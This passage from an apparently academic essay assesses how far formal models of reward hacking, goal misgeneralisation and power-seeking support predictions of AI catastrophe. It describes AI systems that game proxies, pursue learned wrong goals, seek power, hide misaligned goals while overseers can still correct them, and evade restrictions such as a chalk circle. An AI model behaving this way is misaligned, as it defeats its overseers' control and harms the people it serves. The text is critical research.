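The result that true value eventually declines as the proxy rises is fragile, like Levins's result about rates of increase, which a single extra term could reverse. It depends on what a system must give up to raise the proxy further, on the tails of the proxy's errors, and on whether those errors are worst for bad options. Researchers have repeatedly measured this decline in language models, so there is good evidence that it happens, but the theoretical models don't show that it must. In the models where it occurs, the remaining ways to raise the proxy eventually destroy more true value than they add. A theorem that decline follows from this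 structure would be robust but almost true by definition, so it is more useful to find out which systems have the structure.

The prediction of catastrophe depends even more on its assumptions. It requires that true value can fall very far, and that optimisation leads towards the worst outcomes instead of just wasting effort. Independent errors can't produce catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues derive it by assuming that almost every outcome a powerful agent might bring about is bad. This may be true of a superintelligent system, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

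In all the models of decline and catastrophe, the proxy also stays the same while the system optimises it. This shared assumption biases every result toward failure, because in practice developers revise their proxies when they notice a problem. Revision helps only if developers notice in time and can still change the system's objective, so it protects less against an error that looks like success.

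## What do models of goal misgeneralisation have in common?

Goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, can happen even when the reward is correct. More than one goal earns full reward in training, like the steeple and the depot in the delivery driver's case. Which one the system learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers a neural network starts with, and partly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

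All the models of goal misgeneralisation share this core. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an assistant that books flights for Alice. The assistant scores each flight using weights for price, having a stop and flying at night, and it looks for weights that predict Alice's past choices. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which also predict her past choices but imply that she enjoys paying more and flying at night.

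The first three flights in the table make up one of the two choices the assistant learned from, and the last two make up an invented new choice.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Training: one stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
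| New: non-stop, night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

In training, both sets of weights rank the non-stop flight first because the penalty for a stop outweighs everything else. When both flights are non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which Alice likes less.

More data of the same kind would not help, because data that both goals predict equally well can't change the odds between them. Those odds still depend only on the learner's bias. The same problem applies to neural networks, even though they don't follow the rules of probability exactly.

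### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in neural networks. One agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

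Scores alone can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. Changing 2 per cent of levels made the agent go for the coin much more reliably, and changing more helped further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. When experimenters remove the core by using training data that no longer fit both goals equally well, the misgeneralisation largely disappears. This is some evidence that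 the core caused it.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that the training data don't determine which goal a system learns. Their CoinRun system had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. They tested it in levels where the character could walk through the end wall. The estimating part gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, but the acting part continued through the wall in all 114 trials that reached it. The two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same levels.

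### Other learners and imperfect matches

Goal misgeneralisation can also happen without the reinforcement learning used in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer evaluates sums such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknowns, so the computer always asked for their values first. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were consistent with always asking at least one question before answering.

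*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to CoinRun. The experimenters rewarded a language model for correctly answering multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always option A. The model learned to pursue that position instead of the correct answer.

A model can learn a wrong goal even if that goal doesn't fit the training data perfectly. In another game used by Shah and colleagues, agents earn a point for each apple and lose one whenever a monster catches them without a shield. Agents trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training had given them enough information to avoid this mistake, since apples had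 earned points and shields never had. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and they didn't make the same mistake.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about such imperfect matches. The paper calls a situation distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly could lose more than an amount C of the true reward there. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, a share α of training situations is distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, because that policy loses at most 1 in a share α of training situations, or at most ε on average. After training, if a share β of situations is distinguishing,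 the policy can lose more than βC on average.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and training stops once a simulated mouse scores within 2 per cent of the best score. A mouse that always runs to the corner can meet that standard, but it will fail nearly every time if the cheese is always elsewhere after training.

The proposed remedy is to choose training situations by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in that situation. An adversary repeatedly picks the situations with the most regret, so a mouse that ignores cheese will face more and more mazes with cheese in unusual places. A second theorem shows that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward, whatever mix of situations it meets later.

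In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three maze games until about 10 per cent of training levels were distinguishing, and in the third until about 1 per cent were. The best regret-based method avoided the wrong goal at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001 per cent, but it used the true highest possible score for each level. When it used an estimate of that score instead, it did worse than ordinary training in one game. The theorem also assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing situations and that the reward there is correct.

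### Do learners prefer simple goals?

The conceptual account that preceded these experiments relies much more on simplicity. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained system that itself searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the system by its behaviour, so the system could have any objective that produces good behaviour in training. For example, a cleaning robot's objective might be to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean floors well until it discovered that it could vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

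One argument for expecting goal misgeneralisation is that many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so several of the wrong ones will usually be simpler than any right one. On this argument, wrong objectives should be more likely because nearly all training methods favour simple solutions. Later experiments don't require the model to have an internal search or an explicit objective.

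| Model | Assumption about simple goals |
|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Training favours simple goals, and some wrong goals are usually simpler than any right one |
| Langosco and colleagues | Learned proxies tend to be easier to learn, because they use simpler features or offer more frequent feedback |
| Shah and colleagues | The learner's bias matters, but they leave its direction open |
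| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | None; training may produce any policy that scores well enough |

Nobody has a measure of simplicity that predicts which feature an agent will follow in these cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it followed colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Its maze agents also learned from images with the same training algorithm, but shape usually mattered more than colour. Someone could call colour the simpler feature in the first study and shape the simpler one in the second only after seeing the results.

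*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that we could describe any inductive bias as some kind of preference for simplicity, because every bias narrows the possibilities. Similarly, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every predictor favours short descriptions in some language, but no computable predictor favours them in all languages. We can therefore predict little from the claim that a learner prefers simple goals until we specify what counts as simple for that learner.

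A bias towards simplicity can also help designers. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of levels, many strange goals still fitted the data, such as chasing the coin only in levels like those. The agent mostly learned to chase the coin everywhere, which seems a simpler goal.

### One mechanism or a truism?

A sceptic could say that these models were bound to agree, because finite data always fit more than one rule. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that logic alone does not connect the cases a learner has seen with those it hasn't, so every learner needs some inductive bias. If the models have only this in common, each new one just illustrates a fact that nobody doubted. It eliminates no serious rival explanation, so on Schupbach's account it adds no support.

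Goal misgeneralisation is a broad category, which strengthens this objection. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They describe it as having the wrong goal of detecting rulers. By that standard, almost any misleading correlation in a dataset could count as goal misgeneralisation.

The best answer is that the models of agents also make a claim that doesn't follow from the truism. When training data don't determine how a system behaves in a new situation, it could act randomly or get stuck. Goal misgeneralisation requires it to keep its skills and use them to pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck.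 When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles to follow it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

Brown and Young tested more systematically whether behaviour stays coherent. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses in mazes that held only one object, then gave them a choice between two. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. Yet when Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

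So the shared core is part truism and part empirical finding about the kinds of agent researchers have tested. The finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one game or training method, because it holds across a variety of learners. But it is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because the experimenters usually chose training data that fitted two goals. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, though they found the example with the partner in an existing system.

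### The missing direction

The core doesn't specify which wrong goal a system will learn, or how much harm it will do. Shah and colleagues state that their account cannot predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. The core supports the claim that a system could learn an unintended goal, but not that it is likely to learn a dangerous one.

People often try to fill this gap by counting objectives. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, argued that most objectives that fit the data are wrong. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning is impossible. Researchers have trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, but the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, so training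 evidently doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the data.

A count also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we keep Alice's weight for a stop at −5 and let the other two weights range from −5 to 5. About 13 per cent of the combinations that fit her past choices correctly imply that she prefers both cheaper flights and daytime flights. If the two weights range only from −2 to 2, the figure is 23 per cent. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes the same point with an old puzzle, in which three reasonable ways of drawing a random line across a circle give three different probabilities that the line exceeds a given length.

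The post's author still thinks counts provide some evidence, but less when they have little to do with how developers train systems. In the discussion below the post, he compares goals with legs. Most possible DNA strings that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse might give it no legs, but evolution often favours legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours harmless goals in the same way.

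Thorstad adds that a wrong goal may be only slightly wrong. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't threaten humanity. He says no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires, and he expects the range of errors to narrow as systems train in more varied situations. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents hoarded keys and ignored the chests they open, but Thorstad notes that any current language model can explain why an agent shouldn't do this.

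But a model can understand the intended goal without pursuing it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always met her friends in restaurants. During a pandemic, it might know that she prefers video calls and still try to persuade her to go to a restaurant, because it learned to pursue restaurant bookings.

Models of goal misgeneralisation don't predict which wrong goal a system will learn. The strongest reply to this objection is that designers still need to worry, because a correct reward and high training scores don't rule out a harmful goal. The exact goal would also matter less if many different goals gave a capable system a reason to seek power, but that claim depends on separate models of power-seeking. The reply justifies caution and more varied training, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is.

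### What would predict the direction?

To predict which goal a system will learn, a model needs an account of the learner's bias that somebody has estimated from real training runs. Brown and Young provide one for their mazes. In the simplest version of their formula, training an agent from scratch to find one object also gives other objects some value:

value of another object ÷ value of the trained object = learning rates of the features they share ÷ learning rates of all the trained object's features.

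Suppose an agent trained on red crosses learns shape four times as fast as colour. A blue cross then has 80 per cent of the value of a red cross, and a red ring has 20 per cent, so the agent should usually choose the blue cross. The full model also accounts for confusion between features and for earlier training, because an agent that learns to pursue one object and then another keeps some of its first preference. The model uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents in the larger dataset. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than the alternative models they tried.

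Unlike the bare core, this model predicts which goal an agent will pursue, so it could turn out to be wrong. But it covers only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They also had a short list of colours and shapes that a goal could involve, and nobody has such a list for a system that learns from much of the internet.

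The harm a misgeneralised goal could do depends on the situations the system will meet, so even a good prediction of the goal would not be enough to estimate it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies two features of an environment that make it harmful for an agent to slightly confuse a means with an end. The agent can rarely reach states with high reward, and it can often reach states that help it get there but have little reward of their own. For example, a keen traveller can rarely go on holiday but can often go to an airport. If she valued airports even slightly for their own sake, she might spend her time in them and never travel.

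## Do the three groups of models support one another?

Robustness analysis needs a result that several models share. Levins's three models of niches all supported one proposition about uncertain environments, but the three groups of AI risk models have no such shared result. Models of reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation concern which objective a system ends up pursuing, while models of power-seeking take an objective as given and concern what the system would do to achieve it.

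All three groups of models fit a claim as vague as "advanced AI could behave badly", but the theorems about power-seeking don't imply even that, because an agent with exactly the goals its designers intended would often have the same reasons to keep its options open. A wrong goal also doesn't imply a struggle for power over people. In *lower stakes alignment scenario*, Turner imagines an AI system that can affect only one half of the universe, while everybody lives in the other half. The system could still learn the wrong goal and waste its half, but it would have no reason to seek power over anyone. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends partly on the agent's surroundings.

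The models of reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation come closer to a common result. Both groups support the claim that training can produce a system that pursues something its designers didn't want, and both assume that training selects a system by its score. Reward hacking models assume that the rewards are wrong somewhere in training, while goal misgeneralisation models assume that they are right throughout but fit more than one goal. Levins's argument works best when the variants cover every possibility, and these two nearly do, leaving out only training with correct rewards that rule out every wrong goal, which no realistic set of data could achieve. Even so, the shared result is only that training *can* go wrong.

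The two groups may also differ on what the wrong goal would be. Models of reward hacking usually treat the proxy as what the system maximises. In a note on a post by Jacob Stavrianos, Turner calls it a misconception to think that rewards specify a system's goal. He says that rewards change a system during training, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. If he is right, a theorem about the best policy for a proxy may not describe the system that training on that proxy produces. The same problem would affect his own early theorems, in which an agent's goal is its reward function.

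### Steps multiply and routes add

The usual argument for AI catastrophe links the three groups of models in a sequence. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that advanced systems could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and pursue those goals by seeking power. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it.

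Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that an advanced system has a harmful goal, a 50 per cent chance that a system with such a goal seeks power on a large scale, and a 30 per cent chance that people fail to stop a system that does. Multiplying these gives a 6 per cent probability of catastrophe by this path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred.

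If a new theorem raised the second figure from 50 to 75 per cent, the total would rise to 9 per cent, but the chance of a harmful goal would stay at 40 per cent. Support for one step doesn't make another more likely, just as evidence that burglars usually rob unlocked houses doesn't make it more likely that a particular family forgot to lock the door.

Refuting one of several routes to a harmful goal lowers the probability of catastrophe less than refuting a step that every route depends on. Suppose the 40 per cent chance of a harmful goal comes from two independent sources, a 25 per cent chance from faulty rewards and a 20 per cent chance from goal misgeneralisation. (The sum is 45 per cent, but in 5 per cent of cases both happen.) If somebody proved that faulty rewards never lead to harmful goals, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 6 to 3 per cent. If somebody proved that systems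 with harmful goals never seek power, it would fall to zero, because both routes depend on that step.

Some routes to catastrophe don't involve power-seeking. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Many systems that each optimise a slightly wrong proxy could contribute to this without any of them seeking control. If the chance of such a collapse without a takeover is 2 per cent, the total rises from 6 to 8 per cent. We can add these figures because the two outcomes don't overlap, but their causes may affect one another. For example, a society already weakened by bad proxies would find it harder to stop a takeover.

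So reading the models as steps fits the link between a wrong goal and a takeover, and reading them as alternative routes fits the two ways of getting a wrong goal. Neither relationship is robustness in Levins's sense.

### A shared assumption can help or hurt

An assumption that several models share weakens their agreement about a single result. In a chain of steps, it can have the opposite effect.

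Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that trained systems pursue stable goals. If they do, a system has an 80 per cent chance of having a harmful goal, and a system with a harmful goal has a 90 per cent chance of seeking power. If they don't, both chances are 10 per cent. Someone who estimates the two steps separately will put them at 45 and 50 per cent and multiply these to get about 23 per cent. The correct chance that a system has a harmful goal and seeks power is about 37 per cent, because a system with a harmful goal probably pursues stable goals and is therefore more likely to seek power.

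Now suppose the same numbers describe two routes, either of which would be enough. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 73 per cent if they were independent, but it is only about 59 per cent because both depend on stable goals. People who treat many routes to disaster as independent will therefore tend to overestimate the risk, while people who treat many steps that way will tend to underestimate it.

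### How much of the case do the models cover?

The best-known step-by-step argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), which gives six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Models that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | None |
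| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | All three groups |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Power-seeking and goal misgeneralisation |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Power-seeking, in part |
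| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 per cent. He adds a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all the premises, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The original probabilities date from 2021, and AI has advanced so much since then that the first two now look low. Setting both to 100 per cent raises the product to about 10 per cent.

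If the third premise were certain and the other original figures stayed the same, the product would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. If the fourth were also certain, it would rise to 20 per cent. The models can therefore matter a good deal without settling the question, because much of the remaining uncertainty is about how people respond. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power is relevant to the fifth premise, but it addresses only whether a system would try to take control, not whether it would succeed.

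Carlsmith warns that people may underestimate how connected the premises are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have turned out true. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what could save humanity. They name four possibilities: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless enough, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity perishes only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the probability is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is one in 10,000.

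The three groups of models bear mostly on the third possibility, harmless goals, but the obstacles to it overlap with the obstacles to the fourth, reliable detection. A system in conflict with people, for instance, is also harder to monitor. Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles to each possibility as structurally independent, but they later accept this overlap.

### What the groups assume in common

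Even if the three groups did support a single claim, a shared false assumption would make their agreement weaker evidence for it. The table lists six assumptions that recur across the groups, though not in every model.

| Assumption | Power-seeking | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralisation | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed objective | Usual, but Turner and Tadepalli don't need a goal | The proxy stays fixed | The learned goal stays fixed after training | Mostly exaggerates danger |
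| Strong optimisation | Usual, except in Turner and Tadepalli | Needed for catastrophe; Gao and colleagues measured weaker optimisation | The system keeps its skills but needn't be perfect | Exaggerates danger if real systems are weaker |
| One agent | Yes; others are part of the surroundings | Yes | Nearly always; one of Shah and colleagues' agents follows a partner | Either way |
| Surroundings that don't adapt | Yes | Yes, except for El-Mhamdi and Hoang's users, who get hooked | Experimenters choose the new situations | Either way |
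| No human response | Nobody tries again after the agent avoids shutdown | Nobody revises the proxy, except as a remedy | Nobody retrains the system after its first mistake | Mostly exaggerates danger, but can hide conflict |
| Weights that the modeller chooses | How likely each goal is | How likely large errors are, except in Skalse and colleagues | How likely each goal that fits the data is, or which data to use | Either way |

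The assumption that people won't respond to the danger is probably the most important, because it appears in all three groups and is plainly false. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Including such responses in a model could make the estimated danger much lower.

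A simulation that included people's responses could also show more risk. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release because people would correct it if it openly defied them. A simulated agent that nobody can correct has no reason to hide anything. Responses can also come too late if AI improves very quickly, and caution can put careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones.

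Revising the objective isn't a complete answer either. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that a system that keeps learning from human feedback may in effect be maximising long-run human approval, which is also a proxy.

### Who builds the models?

The groups share authors as well as assumptions. Victoria Krakovna worked on both *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* and *Goal Misgeneralization*. Joar Skalse worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and on the formal definition of reward hacking. David Krueger worked on both that definition and the CoinRun experiments. So the groups weren't developed independently, although shared authorship doesn't show that they share a particular error.

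Selection may matter more, since many of these researchers suspected a risk and then built a model to show how it could arise. Carlsmith admits that he and the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are far more worried about it than average. He expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't easily correct. Veit (2019) warns more generally in *Model Pluralism* that a scientific community's norms can bias its results, as when journals prefer findings that pass an arbitrary statistical threshold. He argues that philosophers should judge sets of models together with the history of the science that produced them.

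Suppose researchers try twenty versions of a problem, find danger in five and publish only those. Readers will see five models that agree and won't know about the fifteen versions without danger. The five models still show that danger is possible, since one valid example is enough for that, but they don't show that it is typical.

Nobody has counted the unpublished models of AI risk, so we can't say how strong this effect is. There is some evidence that it isn't very strong. Kwa and colleagues published conditions under which a penalty does protect true value, and Turner has publicly criticised a premise of his own early work. People who doubt the risk also choose their examples, and companies that sell AI have an interest in models that show no danger.

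### Models too simple to contain the danger

To prove a theorem, a modeller must leave out a great deal, and that may include what makes AI dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need to contain to test the argument for what they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. This hypothesis holds that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true or whether any system could optimise that strongly.

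They give the example of a rocket that Alice has pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still can't be used to test Bob's argument, however accurate it is about the rocket. A useful model can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must include a moving Moon.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each requires something of the model:

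- People can't state their values perfectly, because concepts such as "human" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. Harm therefore can't be a basic ingredient of the model, as it would be in a game with one button for helping and another for harming.
- A system with a badly specified goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. The model must let it change or dismantle almost anything.
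- Enough disruption would kill everybody, since people depend on their surroundings. The model must include an outcome that represents extinction.
- A powerful system could get round any restriction. The model must contain at least one of the things that would make this possible: other agents or processes that respond flexibly, a way for the system to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world and therefore breakable, or effects that the designer doesn't know about.

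Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot that must stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or find a trick nobody foresaw. If the model represents the circle as a rule that the robot can't break, the robot in the model will stay inside, but we learn nothing from this about a real robot.

They add two general conditions. The modeller must at least have tried to represent the real situation accurately. A rigorous proof requires that a team of outstanding experts be able to find nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal. Simple Markov decision processes and some forms of poker meet this second condition, but the real world doesn't.

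Kovarik and colleagues don't go through the three groups of models one by one, but most of the models clearly fail. In the office example of Turner and colleagues' theorem, being off is a basic state, and the robot can't dismantle the building or persuade anybody to help it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true value can fall without limit, which might represent extinction, but the goods that people value are basic quantities and the system can't get around its budget. Nearly everything in a CoinRun level is inert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model comes closer to passing, because its agent can take resources from regions where people live.

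The models are still useful despite these failures, because none was designed to test the whole argument for extinction. But the failures make a safe result in any one model weak evidence of safety. A dangerous result can also be weak evidence of danger, so interpreting either one requires checking whether the model left out the means of doing harm as well as the means of preventing it.

Every condition makes a model harder to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues worry that a model meeting all of them would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. The alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful systems, could itself be dangerous. They conclude that if AI extinction risk exists, current scientific methods might not be able to detect it.

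That conclusion is only a possibility, since they don't prove that a solvable model can't meet the conditions. As a partial solution, they suggest that researchers might divide the problem into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. That supports treating the three groups as parts of a longer argument instead of as several tests of the same conclusion, but someone must still show how the parts connect.

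### Models that would add the most

According to the tests for a varied set of models, the most useful model to add would be one that rules out a rival explanation people take seriously. The most serious rival here is that danger appears in the models because they contain a single agent whose environment never resists it. Some researchers have added other agents, with mixed results.

Stavrianos extends Turner and colleagues' idea of power to games with several players. He defines a player's power as the best average reward it could get across its possible goals, given what the others do. In a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is another's loss, the players' total power is lowest when everyone plays as well as possible against everyone else. Suppose two players compete for ten points, and each plays so badly that the other could win eight, so their total power is 16. Once both play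 well, neither can exploit the other's mistakes, and the total falls to ten. Power therefore becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. But the model assumes the players' interests are completely opposed, so some conflict over power was almost inevitable.

Edouard Harris, a researcher at Gladstone AI (not the Harris who wrote about independent lies), drops that assumption. He put two agents with unrelated goals in a simulated 31-square maze. The first, representing a human, learned to act well on its own. The program then froze its behaviour, and the second, representing a powerful AI system, learned the best way to act around it. Positions that were valuable to one agent tended to be less valuable to the other.

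He then stopped the agents from occupying the same square. When both agents planned only a short way ahead, the change reduced the conflict, because both did better by keeping apart. When they planned further ahead, it made the conflict worse, because the AI agent could gain by trapping the human agent in a dead end. Some conflict remained in all four versions, so its existence was more robust than its size.

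Conflict is likely in this model partly because the human agent can't change its behaviour once the AI agent arrives. Each agent's reward is also set at random for each combination of the two agents' positions, so every move by one changes the other's prospects. An AI system confined to Turner's empty half of the universe would not affect people in this way. Edouard Harris describes his evidence as anecdotal because he reports only a few out of hundreds of experiments. He also thinks it would be much more interesting to find settings where such conflict doesn't occur.

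Some models find no danger. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an economic model in which agents get resources through power instead of voluntary trade. An AI system that wants only paperclips could take over by switching on another AI system that specialises in gaining power. But it couldn't be sure of controlling the second system, which is the same problem people face with AI. It therefore leaves that system off, and the takeover doesn't happen.

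This is a valuable counterexample because the system still has a fixed and harmful goal. Its restraint depends on needing a separate system to gain power and being unable to make that system share its goal. If it could gain power by itself or had solved the control problem, it would no longer have this reason to hold back.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a safe result in another way. Many agents use a market mechanism that chooses the outcome they value most in total and charges each agent for the costs it imposes on others. As paperclip production starts to threaten the other agents, they value stopping it more. If another batch is worth 5 to the paperclip maker and stopping is worth 8 to everyone else combined, the mechanism stops production. This works only if the paperclip maker has to obey the mechanism, and the dispute is about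 whether anyone could make a very powerful system obey.

Economists also study how an employer, or principal, can get good work from an agent who knows things the employer doesn't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this theory to groups of language models and argues that the theory already has concepts for agents that secretly pursue their own goals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, however, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the feared disaster doesn't fit what economists have found about agency failures. The theory can support both views because its conclusions depend on what the principal can observe and enforce. Economists have mostly studied principals and agents of similar ability, so a better test would be a model in which the agent is far more capable and the principal can still respond.

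Models of learning could help connect the groups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which training should prevent a wrong goal, and Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated proxy causes no decline. But these results don't cover what happens after training, and in most models of power-seeking the modeller supplies the goal. Krakovna and Kramar connect the two stages, though only by assuming that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely.

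A stronger test would replace that assumption with an estimate of which goals training favours, then put the resulting agent among people who notice its behaviour and can change it. Such a model might well be too complicated for a proof, but Kovarik and colleagues allow that an environment nobody can solve could still be useful for experiments. Researchers could run the model many times with different human responses to see when the danger disappears.

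## What evidence would carry the models' conclusions over to real AI systems?

The theorems about AI risk apply to a real system only if it meets their conditions. Three conditions recur: the system must have an objective that stays much the same across situations, optimise hard enough to find the behaviour that the theorem describes, and face choices like those in the model. Weisberg asks how often the core structure occurs in real systems, which for AI means asking how often trained systems meet these conditions. Researchers can test some of them directly on large language models and also look for indirect support.

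### Evidence for one prediction can support another

The theory of continental drift implies that many places once had a different climate. It also helped to explain streaks that scientists found in the lava on the ocean floor in the 1950s. The direction of these streaks depends on when the lava erupted. The streaks support the theory, and so they indirectly support the claim about ancient climates. In *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, Lehtinen takes this example from the philosophers Laudan and Leplin to explain how data can support a result that nobody can check.

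He credits Elizabeth Lloyd with this argument for climate models. Suppose two models share a core, and one matches rainfall records while the other matches ocean temperature records. If both predict the same future warming, and the core produces both the matches and the forecast, then both sets of records support the forecast. Before the comparison, nobody had a reason to connect the rainfall records with the second model's forecast.

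Indirect support still fails if the measured result and the forecast depend on different assumptions. This can easily happen, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of reward hacking shows. In the example with two goods and a fixed budget, true value peaks at the same point under both formulas, so watching it rise and start to fall wouldn't reveal whether catastrophe would follow. Measurements of decline in language models therefore do little to support predictions of catastrophe, even when the same model predicts both the decline and the catastrophe.

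Tuning is a further problem, as it is for climate models. Smeenk and Gallagher's *Validating the Universe in a Box* (2020) discusses simulations of galaxy formation, which contain many artificial components and improvised fixes. Modellers can tune these until the simulated sky looks real, but the match may come from errors that happen to cancel. Simulations also predicted swarms of dwarf galaxies around large ones such as the Milky Way, but astronomers found far fewer. Smeenk and Gallagher conclude that agreement among simulations isn't sufficient, and that matching data nobody used to build a simulation is much better evidence. We should therefore ask whether a simplified model predicted each finding about language models or was built to fit it.

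### Do language models exploit the measure?

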